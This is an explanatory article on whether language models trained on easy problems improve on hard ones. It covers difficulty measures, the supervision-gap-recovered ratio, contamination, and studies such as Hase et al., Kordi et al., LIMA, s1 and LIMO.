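# Training on easier data for harder tasks, and whether data scarcity limits AI capability

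## The two questions and how difficulty is measured

A model shows easy-to-hard generalisation when it improves on hard test problems after training only on easier ones. Researchers study this mainly in large language models, because correct answers to hard problems are expensive to obtain. A graduate-level physics question needs a specialist, who takes longer to answer it and is more likely to get it wrong than a teacher answering a school exercise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) places the topic within scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a reliable training signal when people find it difficult to judge its outputs.

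A related question is whether a shortage of data limits what AI systems can do. People have written a finite amount of text, and developers must buy the most specialised material or commission it from experts.

The two questions are connected because easy data can replace hard data to the extent that training on it improves performance on hard tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that if this transfer worked, existing datasets might already be enough to extend what models can do. If transfer is limited, developers have to assemble a suitable mix of difficulties, including the hard data that is expensive to produce. Good transfer would ease a shortage of hard exercises, but it would not show whether there is enough text, because most transfer experiments start with a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens of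 text, some of it advanced.

### The training stages and their data

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (a token is the unit of text the model reads, about three quarters of an English word). Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but tends to continue a text instead of answering a question.

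Fine-tuning trains the base model further on worked examples, which are questions paired with good responses. The training objective hardly changes. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the model still learns to give each next token a high probability, but only the response tokens count. Every example therefore needs a complete response, and for hard questions it is the responses that are scarce. In-context learning is a related method that takes fewer resources, because the worked examples go into the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Hase and colleagues count in-context learning as a form of training.

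Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards needs only problems and a program that can check the answers. It doesn't need worked responses, because the model writes the reasoning itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 when the model's answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise. In the version of RL it uses, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents open models, compares mathematical results with known answers and runs code against test cases, giving a reward only if every test passes. This kind of RL doesn't extend to tasks whose results no program can check. For those, developers often train a grader, a second model that scores answers, and the grader needs its own labelled data.

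The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model, used about 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion in fine-tuning and RL together. For SmolLM3, also open, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. The worked examples and checked problems used in fine-tuning and RL thus make up less than one per cent of each model's training tokens, though the absolute amounts are large. The fine-tuning set in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, contains 9.01 million samples.

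### Measures of difficulty

Before claiming that a model trained on easy problems improved on hard ones, a researcher has to sort the problems by difficulty. One way is to rely on human judgement: the school grade at which pupils meet a question, an expert's rating on a short scale, or the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution. Hase and colleagues also use the cognitive skill a question requires, from factual recall to evaluation, and two rough proxies, question length and answer length.

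Human measures are practical because people can apply them before any model has tried the problem. They also indicate cost, since a question that people find hard is usually expensive to label. But they are coarse, and the cut-offs are conventions. For school mathematics problems, Hase and colleagues call two or three steps easy and six to eleven steps hard; for a set of science questions, they have only two levels, high school and college. Difficulty for people may also differ from difficulty for a model. Kordi and colleagues point out that language models can struggle with tasks that people find trivial, such as counting.

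Another way to measure difficulty is to have one model attempt each problem several times and record its pass rate, the share of independent attempts that are correct. A model that solves a problem in two of eight attempts has a pass rate of 25%. This measure suits RL, which already produces such attempts, but a handful of them gives only a rough estimate. If the true pass rate is 25%, the standard error over eight attempts is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 8, or about 15 percentage points. Two problems with measured rates of 12.5% and 37.5% may therefore be equally hard. Pass rates also depend on the model and rise as it improves. Every problem the model never solves has a pass rate of 0%, so the measure can't distinguish problems that are slightly too hard for the model from those that are far too hard.

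Item response theory (IRT) estimates question difficulty and solver ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. It comes from educational testing, where the solvers are pupils. Kordi and colleagues put language models in their place and took the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset from a public leaderboard. They used the simplest version, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model:

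P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability number and each question has one difficulty number. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3. For a model of ability 2, the chances are 88% and 27%. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. A fitting program adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted chances match the table as closely as possible.

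Joint estimation helps most when the table has gaps. If only strong models attempted a question, the share of correct answers would make it look easier than it is, and IRT corrects for the strength of those models. If every model answered every question, the one-parameter version ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them right, and adds only a common scale for questions and models.

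The one-parameter formula doesn't account for guessing. A model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of answering a four-option multiple-choice question correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes two fuller versions. The two-parameter formula adds a number for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and the three-parameter formula also adds a floor for guessing. If a model's ability is 3 units below a question's difficulty, the one-parameter formula gives it a 5% chance of answering correctly. A floor of 25% raises this to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 29%. Without the floor, lucky guesses by weak models make a hard multiple-choice question look easier than it is.

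All these versions also assume that one number can describe a model's ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that two models with the same overall score may do well on different groups of questions. An ability estimate also carries over from one group of test-takers to another only under certain conditions, which *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists and which include a good fit between the formula and each question. Many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few base models, so thousands of rows may amount to far fewer independent observations.

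The choice of measure can determine the result of an experiment. Human and model-based rankings often disagree, so a test set of "hard" college questions may contain many that are easy for the model, and success on that set would be weak evidence of transfer. Human difficulty is the natural measure for the cost of data, but a researcher needs a model-based measure to test whether a model has moved beyond the level of its training examples.

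### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues express the value of easy data as a ratio, the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The SGR is calculated from three scores, all on hard test problems. "Untrained" is the model's score without any examples, "easy" is its score after training on easy data, and "hard" is its score after training on hard data. If these are 40, 52 and 55, hard data adds 15 points and easy data adds 12, so the SGR is 12/15, or 80%. An SGR of 0% means that easy data didn't help, and 100% means that it helped as much as hard data. The SGR can be above 100% if easy data helps more than hard data, or below 0% if easy data makes the model worse.

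When training on hard data helps little, the denominator is small, so small changes in the scores can change the ratio a lot. The table below shows the effect of changing individual scores by one point, starting from two sets of scores.

| Untrained | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 55 | 80% |
| 40 | 53 | 55 | 87% |
| 40 | 41 | 42 | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 42 | 0% |
| 40 | 42 | 42 | 100% |
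| 40 | 42 | 41 | 200% |

With a 15-point gap, one point of noise in the easy score shifts the SGR by 7 percentage points. With a two-point gap, it shifts the SGR by 50 percentage points, enough to move it from 50% to 0% or 100%. If the hard score fell to 40, the SGR would be undefined because the gap would be zero.

An error of one point is also small compared with the standard error of these tests. The standard error of an accuracy p on N questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, a formula that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies to language models. For a score of 40%, the standard error is 2 points with 600 questions and 1 point with 2,400. Hard test sets are seldom that large, for the same reason that hard training sets are not. Hase and colleagues, for example, had 603 college-level questions.

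Some of this error comes from chance in the model's answers, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Averaging does not reduce the error that comes from which questions were drawn for the test. Comparing two models question by question does, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. In Wang's example, a coding test of 164 questions, two models that each score about 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test if the analyst treats their scores separately, but by only 2 to 4 points with averaging and a question-by-question comparison.

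The error margins that Hase and colleagues report show the effect on SGR. Their 95% intervals range from plus or minus 10 percentage points on 1,588 hard school science questions to plus or minus 93 points on 427 hard trivia questions, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any conclusion about easy data.

The untrained score can also distort the SGR. A base model may fail a question because it answers in the wrong format, and a few training examples of any difficulty will fix that. Suppose format errors lower the untrained score from 40 to 20 in the example with scores of 40, 52 and 55. The SGR rises from 80% to 32/35, or 91%, even though the easy data is no better, so readers need the underlying scores as well as the ratio.

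### What an improvement can mean

Discussions of easy-to-hard generalisation often conflate three claims: that easy data beats no training, that easy data is as good as hard data, and that easy data teaches the model something new. If a model scores 40 without training, 52 after training on easy data and 55 after training on hard data, easy data beats no training but falls 3 points short of hard data. If all three scores are 40, easy data is as good as hard data, but neither improves the model's score.

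Experiments make different comparisons. SGR compares easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues measure the change from the untrained model at each level of difficulty. One comparison can give a favourable result and the other an unfavourable one without contradiction, even on the same questions.

Even together, the three scores cannot establish that easy data teaches a model something new, because they don't identify the source of the improvement. A model may go from 40 to 52 because it learned a method from the easy examples, or because the examples led it to rely on a method it had from pretraining but had seldom used. Bringing out an ability the model already has from pretraining is called elicitation.

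In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate the two by what a model can produce within a practical number of attempts. They call training elicitation when it makes answers the model can already produce within that limit more likely, and capability creation when it brings new answers within the limit. For example, a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

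Li and Liu give a formula for what RL ideally does to such a problem when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(r/β), where r is the extra reward for being correct and β is the strength of the penalty. With r = 1 and β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 148. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 3 to 2, so the pass rate rises from 1% to about 60%. On a test with one attempt per question, this looks like a new ability, although the model could already find the answer 1% of the time. If the starting chance were one in a billion, the same training would raise it to about 148 in a billion, and no test would show a change.

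Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, and that either can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model takes from its training set. For each example, they take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, then add up the differences. If the errors on four examples are 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final average is 1 bit, the model has absorbed 3 bits. The idea is that a latent ability may need very little data to surface, whereas a new one has to be learned from the training set.

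Hase and colleagues suspect that their results come from elicitation, in which easy examples draw out what a model already learned in pretraining. They gave some models only eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, and they do not claim to have taught entirely new skills. If so, easy examples can replace hard ones only where pretraining has already covered the hard material. A high SGR would then not show that models can do without difficult data, because much of that data would still be needed in the pretraining text.

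Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can raise a model's test score without improving its skill. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count both exact copies and copies with altered wording or punctuation as contamination, but note that researchers dispute whether altered copies should count. Test questions can enter the training data through copies of the test files on the web, solution write-ups in blogs and teaching materials, fine-tuning sets with similar questions, or deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026).

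Contamination inflates scores, and it can also distort SGR. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 15% of the hard test questions but reproduces them only after a few examples have shown it the expected form of answer. Easy and hard examples would show this equally well, so both would raise the score from 40 to 55, and the SGR would be 100% without any transfer of skill from easy problems to hard ones. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility for RL, where training may cue a model to retrieve memorised answers. Unlike a memorised answer, which helps only on its own question, a real skill elicited by training would also help on problems the model has never seen.

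Searching the training data for test questions won't catch all contamination, because many developers keep their data private and searches for exact matches miss reworded copies. Wu and colleagues instead show the model only the first part of a test question and check whether it can reproduce the rest or give the correct answer. They also test it on random arithmetic problems generated after its release, which it cannot have memorised. Hase and colleagues say they could not rule out contamination in their own experiments, and they recommend test sets that are private or newer than the model's pretraining data.

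## Fine-tuning on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Two earlier studies that Hase and colleagues discuss found that hard examples worked better than easy ones. BERT, an early language model, answered commonsense questions better after training on hard examples than on easy ones, and GPT-3 models did better when the examples in their prompt took many reasoning steps. Hase and colleagues then provided the first strong evidence for using easy data. On four datasets, easy examples improved a model's answers to hard questions about as much as hard examples did, or somewhat less.

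### Results with eight to 160 examples

Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model with 70 billion parameters (weights). They used four datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for American school grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, from which they used the high-school and college questions in five scientific subjects. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8k contains school math word problems.

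They trained the model in three ways. For in-context learning, they put ten examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two. For a linear probe, they left the model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations to score each answer option. They also used QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. The probe and QLoRA each had 160 examples, because more would have left too few hard questions for testing.

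The supervision gap recovered (SGR), the gain from easy data as a share of the gain from hard data, was between 70% and 100%. The table gives the figures for in-context learning.

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | SGR and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 (1,588 questions) | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | High school | College (603) | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts (427) | 72% ± 93 |
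| GSM8k | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps (333) | 79% ± 60 |

Only the ARC figure is precise, and it covers a modest step in difficulty. On GSM8k the interval starts at 19%, so easy data may have delivered about a fifth of the benefit of hard data or all of it. Hase and colleagues tested only whether the SGR differs from zero. They call their results statistically significant, but the p-value for MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they included test questions of every difficulty, which made the samples larger, all the results were significant.

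The other training methods gave similar figures, except that fine-tuning with QLoRA on easy GSM8k problems transferred less well to hard ones. On ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, the SGR with QLoRA stayed between 70% and 100%. Model size made little difference. On MMLU, the SGR was near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues widened the gap in difficulty by testing the model on college-level MMLU questions after showing it school science questions from ARC. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The difference in accuracy is small. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised the model's score on the whole MMLU set by 8.5 points, from 48.3% to 56.8%. If the gain on college questions was similar, the fall from 74% to 57% amounts to about 1.5 points. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a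 summary for the Allen Institute for AI, can therefore describe college-level scores after third-grade training as "almost as good" as those after college-level training. The school questions also come from a different dataset, so difficulty alone may not explain the shortfall against high-school MMLU examples.

### When easy questions are the better purchase

Hard data costs more than easy data and contains more errors. Hase and colleagues tested whether either difference is enough to make easy data the better choice, even for a developer who cares only about hard questions.

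To compare costs, they assumed that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one, so 80 hard questions cost the same as 160 easy ones. They trained linear probes on sets of 10 to 320 questions and compared sets of equal cost. The easy set led to higher scores on hard test questions more often than not. To account for labeling errors, they assumed that hard data has twice the error rate of easy data. On MMLU, easy data was the better choice once at least 10% of its labels, and therefore at least 20% of the hard data's labels, were wrong.

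The assumed error rates are plausible. Hase and colleagues cite estimates of expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These imply error rates of about 10% and at least 28%. The cost ratio has weaker support. They note that it matches the mix of questions in their MMLU set, 1,143 high-school and 603 college, but the number of questions is a poor guide to what each one cost.

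The savings from using easy examples are also small at this scale. If 160 examples are enough, a developer can afford hard ones. Cost matters more when training takes many thousands of examples, but these experiments used at most 320.

### Why a few easy examples might be enough

Hase and colleagues attribute their results to elicitation. They propose that easy and hard examples bring out knowledge from pretraining about equally well, possibly because the model internally represents whether a piece of text is true. Examples with correct answers would encourage it to choose the option it represents as true, and it would then do the same on other subjects and difficulty levels.

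Their scores fit this idea. On GSM8k, eight examples of mixed difficulty raised the model's accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. A model doesn't learn arithmetic from eight problems, so it must have had most of the ability beforehand. On MMLU, the model scored 56.8% with ten examples in the prompt and 52.8% after fine-tuning on 160. If the examples were teaching the subject matter, the model should have scored higher with 160, although prompting and fine-tuning also differ in other ways.

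The examples do more than show the model how to format its answer. Hase and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained trivially simple questions in the right format. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt did significantly better than the others, although all of them had the same format. Some of the prompts differed in the difficulty of their examples, so the result is also evidence that difficulty matters. In one case, hard StrategyQA examples did not help Llama-2-70b at all.

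The hypothesis remains untested for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as open scientific problems. Hase and colleagues needed known answers to score the model, so they used only "hard" questions that people had already answered.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) objected that Hase and colleagues had measured difficulty with coarse levels and rules of thumb. They gave every question in six datasets a numerical difficulty rating. For three datasets they used human records: the percentage of students who solved each competition mathematics problem, programmers' results on the website Codeforces, and players' results on chess puzzles from Lichess. For GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions, they used the answers of thousands of language models. They calculated most of the ratings with item response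 theory, which estimates difficulty and ability together. For programmers and chess players, whose skill changes over time, they used Glicko-2, an extension of the Elo ratings used in chess.

Kordi and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues found fine-tuning helped most on questions as difficult as the training examples, and that transfer to questions of other difficulty weakened as the training examples became harder.

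Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, studied transfer from hard questions to easy ones. They built pairs of questions in which one is strictly harder than the other, and found that models sometimes solve the harder question but fail the easier one because redundant information distracts them or they misread the question. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%. Hard examples improved consistency, both in fine-tuning and in the prompt. Hase and colleagues had more mixed results on easy test questions, with hard examples working better for some datasets and easy examples for others.

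In a study published in November 2025 and presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, Kordi and colleagues examined both directions on a finer scale. They sorted the questions of six benchmarks by IRT difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal-sized bins. Besides ARC and GSM8K, they used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks on which language models had done poorly; the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems; and MuSR, which asks about long stories such as murder mysteries. Each bin held about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only about 76 for MuSR.

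Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models' developers had already trained all seven to respond to requests, a step called instruction tuning. In each run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning.

The gains were mostly limited to bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest bin improved its results on other easy questions, but they worsened quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made it worse at easy questions. On ARC, hardly any training bin changed its scores. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, while the Llama models showed none for most bins. Across the benchmarks, the gains shrank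 as the gap in difficulty grew, and scores eventually fell below those of the untrained model. Smaller and larger models showed the same pattern. Kordi and colleagues conclude that doing well on a test of only very hard problems does not guarantee that a model can handle easy ones.

Something other than difficulty may have caused some of the losses. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions that come with MATH, every model got much worse. They therefore had Qwen and Llama models write new solutions, and used those that reached the correct answer. The models presumably solved the hardest problems least often, so the hardest bins may have kept more of the harmful original solutions.

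Individual results are also noisy. Kordi and colleagues used one random seed, while Hase and colleagues used five. The standard error of a 50% score is almost 6 points with 76 test questions, compared with 1.4 points with 1,200. The pattern across many bins and models is more reliable than any single gain or loss.

### Questions that are hard for people and questions that are hard for models

Kordi and colleagues also compared IRT difficulty with human measures of difficulty, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure predicted IRT difficulty consistently across datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro. School level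 also predicted IRT difficulty poorly.

Their examples show how far the rankings can differ. The hardest ARC bin contains a third-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both much larger than the models in the fine-tuning experiments, got it wrong. The hardest MMLU-Pro bin has a high-school question about the minimum sample size for an opinion poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the answer options include both 1,536 and 1,537. A college question about classifying an enzyme is in the easiest bin, perhaps because the definition of the enzyme class is enough to answer it.

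The correlations are probably weaker than they would be over a full range of difficulty, because Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest level of MATH and only the harder of ARC's two parts. Hase and colleagues combined both parts of ARC and found that accuracy declined as questions became harder by human standards. A human measure of difficulty can predict average accuracy over large groups of questions even if it is poor at predicting whether a model will answer a single question correctly.

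A question with a wrong answer key would also look hard, because good models' correct answers would be marked wrong. The rolling-ball question might seem to be mislabelled, since its answer seems obvious. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin, which is too few to explain the ranking. They do not report a training run without those questions, so the effect of the mislabelling on transfer is unknown.

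Model-based rankings also depend on researchers' choices. Ding and colleagues got their best results from the simplest IRT formula and from a version that allows for guessing. Kordi and colleagues rejected the versions with extra parameters because they produced odd rankings. With the most complex one, questions that no model could answer landed near the middle of the difficulty scale. Their chosen ranking barely changed when they recalculated it from a random quarter of the models. That shows they had enough models, but a random quarter would still contain the same model families, with the same weaknesses. As a better check, they tested two newer Qwen3 models that had played no part in the ranking, and these also did worse on the harder bins.

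### Whether the results conflict

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Hase and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mainly a base model, 70 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, 1 to 14 billion parameters |
| Training examples | 8 to 160 in the main experiments | About 76 to 1,200, with five passes |
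| Measure of difficulty | Mainly human | IRT |
| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Comparison | Training on hard data | No fine-tuning |

The results on ARC are compatible. Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples were equally useful, while Kordi and colleagues found that neither helped much. The difference in starting models can explain this. A base model still has to learn to answer questions, and ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's score on ARC from 85.9% to 91.8%. An instruction-tuned model has already made that improvement, so the lack of a gain on ARC doesn't mean that easy data is worse than hard data.

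The MMLU-Pro results are harder to reconcile. Kordi and colleagues don't report scores for training and testing on the same bin, so no one can calculate an exact SGR from their results. But training on neighbouring bins, a fair substitute for hard data, improved scores on hard questions more than training on distant, easy bins did.

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human measures of difficulty, since a training set that is easy for people may include many questions that are hard for a model. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found a high SGR when they ranked questions by how much probability smaller models gave to the correct answer. However, they compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, a smaller gap in difficulty than between the easiest and hardest tenths.

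The amount of training may also matter. In the QLoRA experiments, Hase and colleagues updated the weights about 12 times, while making five passes through an MMLU-Pro bin in batches of eight takes about 750 updates. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the learning rates and methods differ, but longer training on one narrow band of questions could specialise a model in a way that a dozen updates can't. Neither group tested this by varying the amount of training.

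Two further results suggest that elicitation and specialisation both occur. Kordi and colleagues tried two smaller benchmarks with fewer than 55 questions per bin, and their instruction-tuned models showed no meaningful sign of learning. The base model had gained from ten examples, which makes sense if those examples elicited an ability that instruction tuning had already brought out in the other models. On GSM8k, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked better on easy and medium problems and hard examples worked better on hard ones, a version of the pattern that Kordi and colleagues later described.

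The two studies support different decisions for a developer buying data. Questions that are easy for people cost less and can still be useful, because many are hard for models. Questions that are easy for the model are a poor choice for improving an instruction-tuned model on its hardest problems. A more direct test would fine-tune a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same bins and report the same-bin scores. It would also need stronger models, because newer systems start from much higher scores on these benchmarks, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add. Neither study found that transfer changed much with size, but the largest models they fine-tuned had about 70 billion and 14 billion parameters.

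### A change of form

Easy and hard questions can also differ in the kind of task they involve. BBH mixes different reasoning tasks, so its easiest and hardest bins probably contain different kinds of problems, and a model may fail to transfer between them for that reason.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, presented the same problems in different forms. Their main task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps when some can run in parallel. For example, if preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and serving takes 5 and has to come last, the answer is 35 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph that lists which step leads to which, and as a Python function with its input. They trained models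 from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one form and tested them on all three.

Training reliably helped only with the form of the task that the model had practised. Models trained on graphs or code showed little or no improvement on the same task in ordinary language, and some got worse. On a question about a fishing trip, one model trained on graphs added up all the steps and answered 85 minutes. The correct answer was 80, because two five-minute steps could run in parallel. Mathematics problems showed a similar gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems written as code scored 58.5% on problems in that form but 24.0% on problems written in words. When trained on problems in words instead, the same model scored 40.5% on them.

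To compare a change of form with a change of difficulty, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 small planning problems and tested them on larger ones in the same form. Reinforcement learning (RL), training on a stronger model's solutions and training on the model's own correct solutions all improved results on the larger problems. Only fine-tuning on answers without reasoning failed. Since transfer between forms was close to zero or negative, they conclude that a change of form is harder for current models than a change of difficulty. The comparison depends on how much larger the test problems are, and a large enough increase might do as much harm as a change of form.

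The failure of bare answers may also help explain the weak transfer that Kordi and colleagues found. Their published examples show bare answers for ARC and BBH but worked solutions for GSM8K, where the Qwen models transferred moderately well. Bare answers don't always prevent transfer, though. Hase and colleagues used them for ARC and MMLU, where easy examples did best.

Training on problems in another form can still prepare a model for problems in ordinary language. Lin and colleagues used RL to train the small Qwen model for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, and it solved 78.2% of the planning problems in ordinary language. It solved 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone, and only 43.1% when the graphs came second. With code first, 40 steps on code and then 40 on ordinary language gave 38.2%, less than the 53.8% from 40 steps on ordinary language alone. A large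 supply of graph problems could therefore reduce the need for examples in ordinary language, but in these experiments it could not replace them.

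## What small curated question sets can teach

In Kordi and colleagues' experiments, training instruction-tuned models on easy questions did little to improve their performance on hard ones. In early 2025, two groups got much larger gains with about 1,000 examples by choosing hard questions and attaching long worked solutions. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model doubled or tripled its score on a difficult mathematics competition. The gain could come from the choice of questions, the solutions, or what the model had already learned in pretraining.

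### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023), the forerunner of this work, dealt with general requests instead of hard problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts paired with responses. They took 750 of these pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 new prompts, people rated the model's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

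Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In tests on a smaller model, training on more varied prompts and better responses improved its answers, but training on a larger number of similar examples did not.

However, people's preferences are weak evidence of reasoning ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model got many more mathematics questions wrong, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its responses.

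### How s1 and LIMO chose their questions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then narrowed the set in three steps:

- **Quality:** They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
- **Difficulty:** They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496.
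- **Variety:** They repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000. The total includes 384 questions that they had set aside from sources they trusted.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on this set five times over, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered more heavily in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then those that strong reasoning models solved too often. They sampled across topics from the rest, leaving 817 problems. They collected solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept those with explanations of difficult steps and frequent checks of the work. They then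 fine-tuned the same Qwen model.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | s1 before | s1 after | LIMO before | LIMO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
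| MATH500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The "before" scores differ although both groups started with the same model. On AIME, Muennighoff and colleagues scored one answer per question, while Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 answers per question. The competition has only 30 questions, so the ten-point difference is three questions.

### The effect of the questions

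To test their selection, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other question sets, still using Gemini's solutions. The model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the quality-filtered pool. It scored 26.7%, no better than before training, when the 1,000 questions were chosen only for variety. Training on the full 59,000 questions raised the score to 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000.

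Selection seems to matter, but the evidence is thin. The model trained on selected questions solved four more AIME questions than the one trained on random questions. On MATH500, training on random questions raised the score from 84.0% to 90.6%, about three quarters of the gain from selected ones. On AIME, the 95% interval for the difference between training on the full set and training on the selected 1,000 runs from 13 points in favour of the selected set to 20 points in favour of the full one.

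Ye and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training the model on 500 easy competition problems, 500 harder ones or 500 past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote long solutions for all of them. Training on the past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, which Ye and colleagues describe as a 16-point improvement from changing the problems alone. If they measured this from the easiest set, that set gave about 35.5%. The model scored 16.5% before training, so the easy problems would have produced about 19 of the 35 points gained with the AIME problems, a supervision gap recovered of about 54%.

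Past AIME problems resemble the test, so difficulty isn't the only thing that changed. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, so selecting for difficulty changes the solutions too.

### Solutions from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The teacher writes out its reasoning and answer, and the student learns to predict that text token by token. The student therefore trains on every written step, including false starts and corrections, rather than on the final answer alone. The 1,000 solutions in s1 contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as the whole LIMA set.

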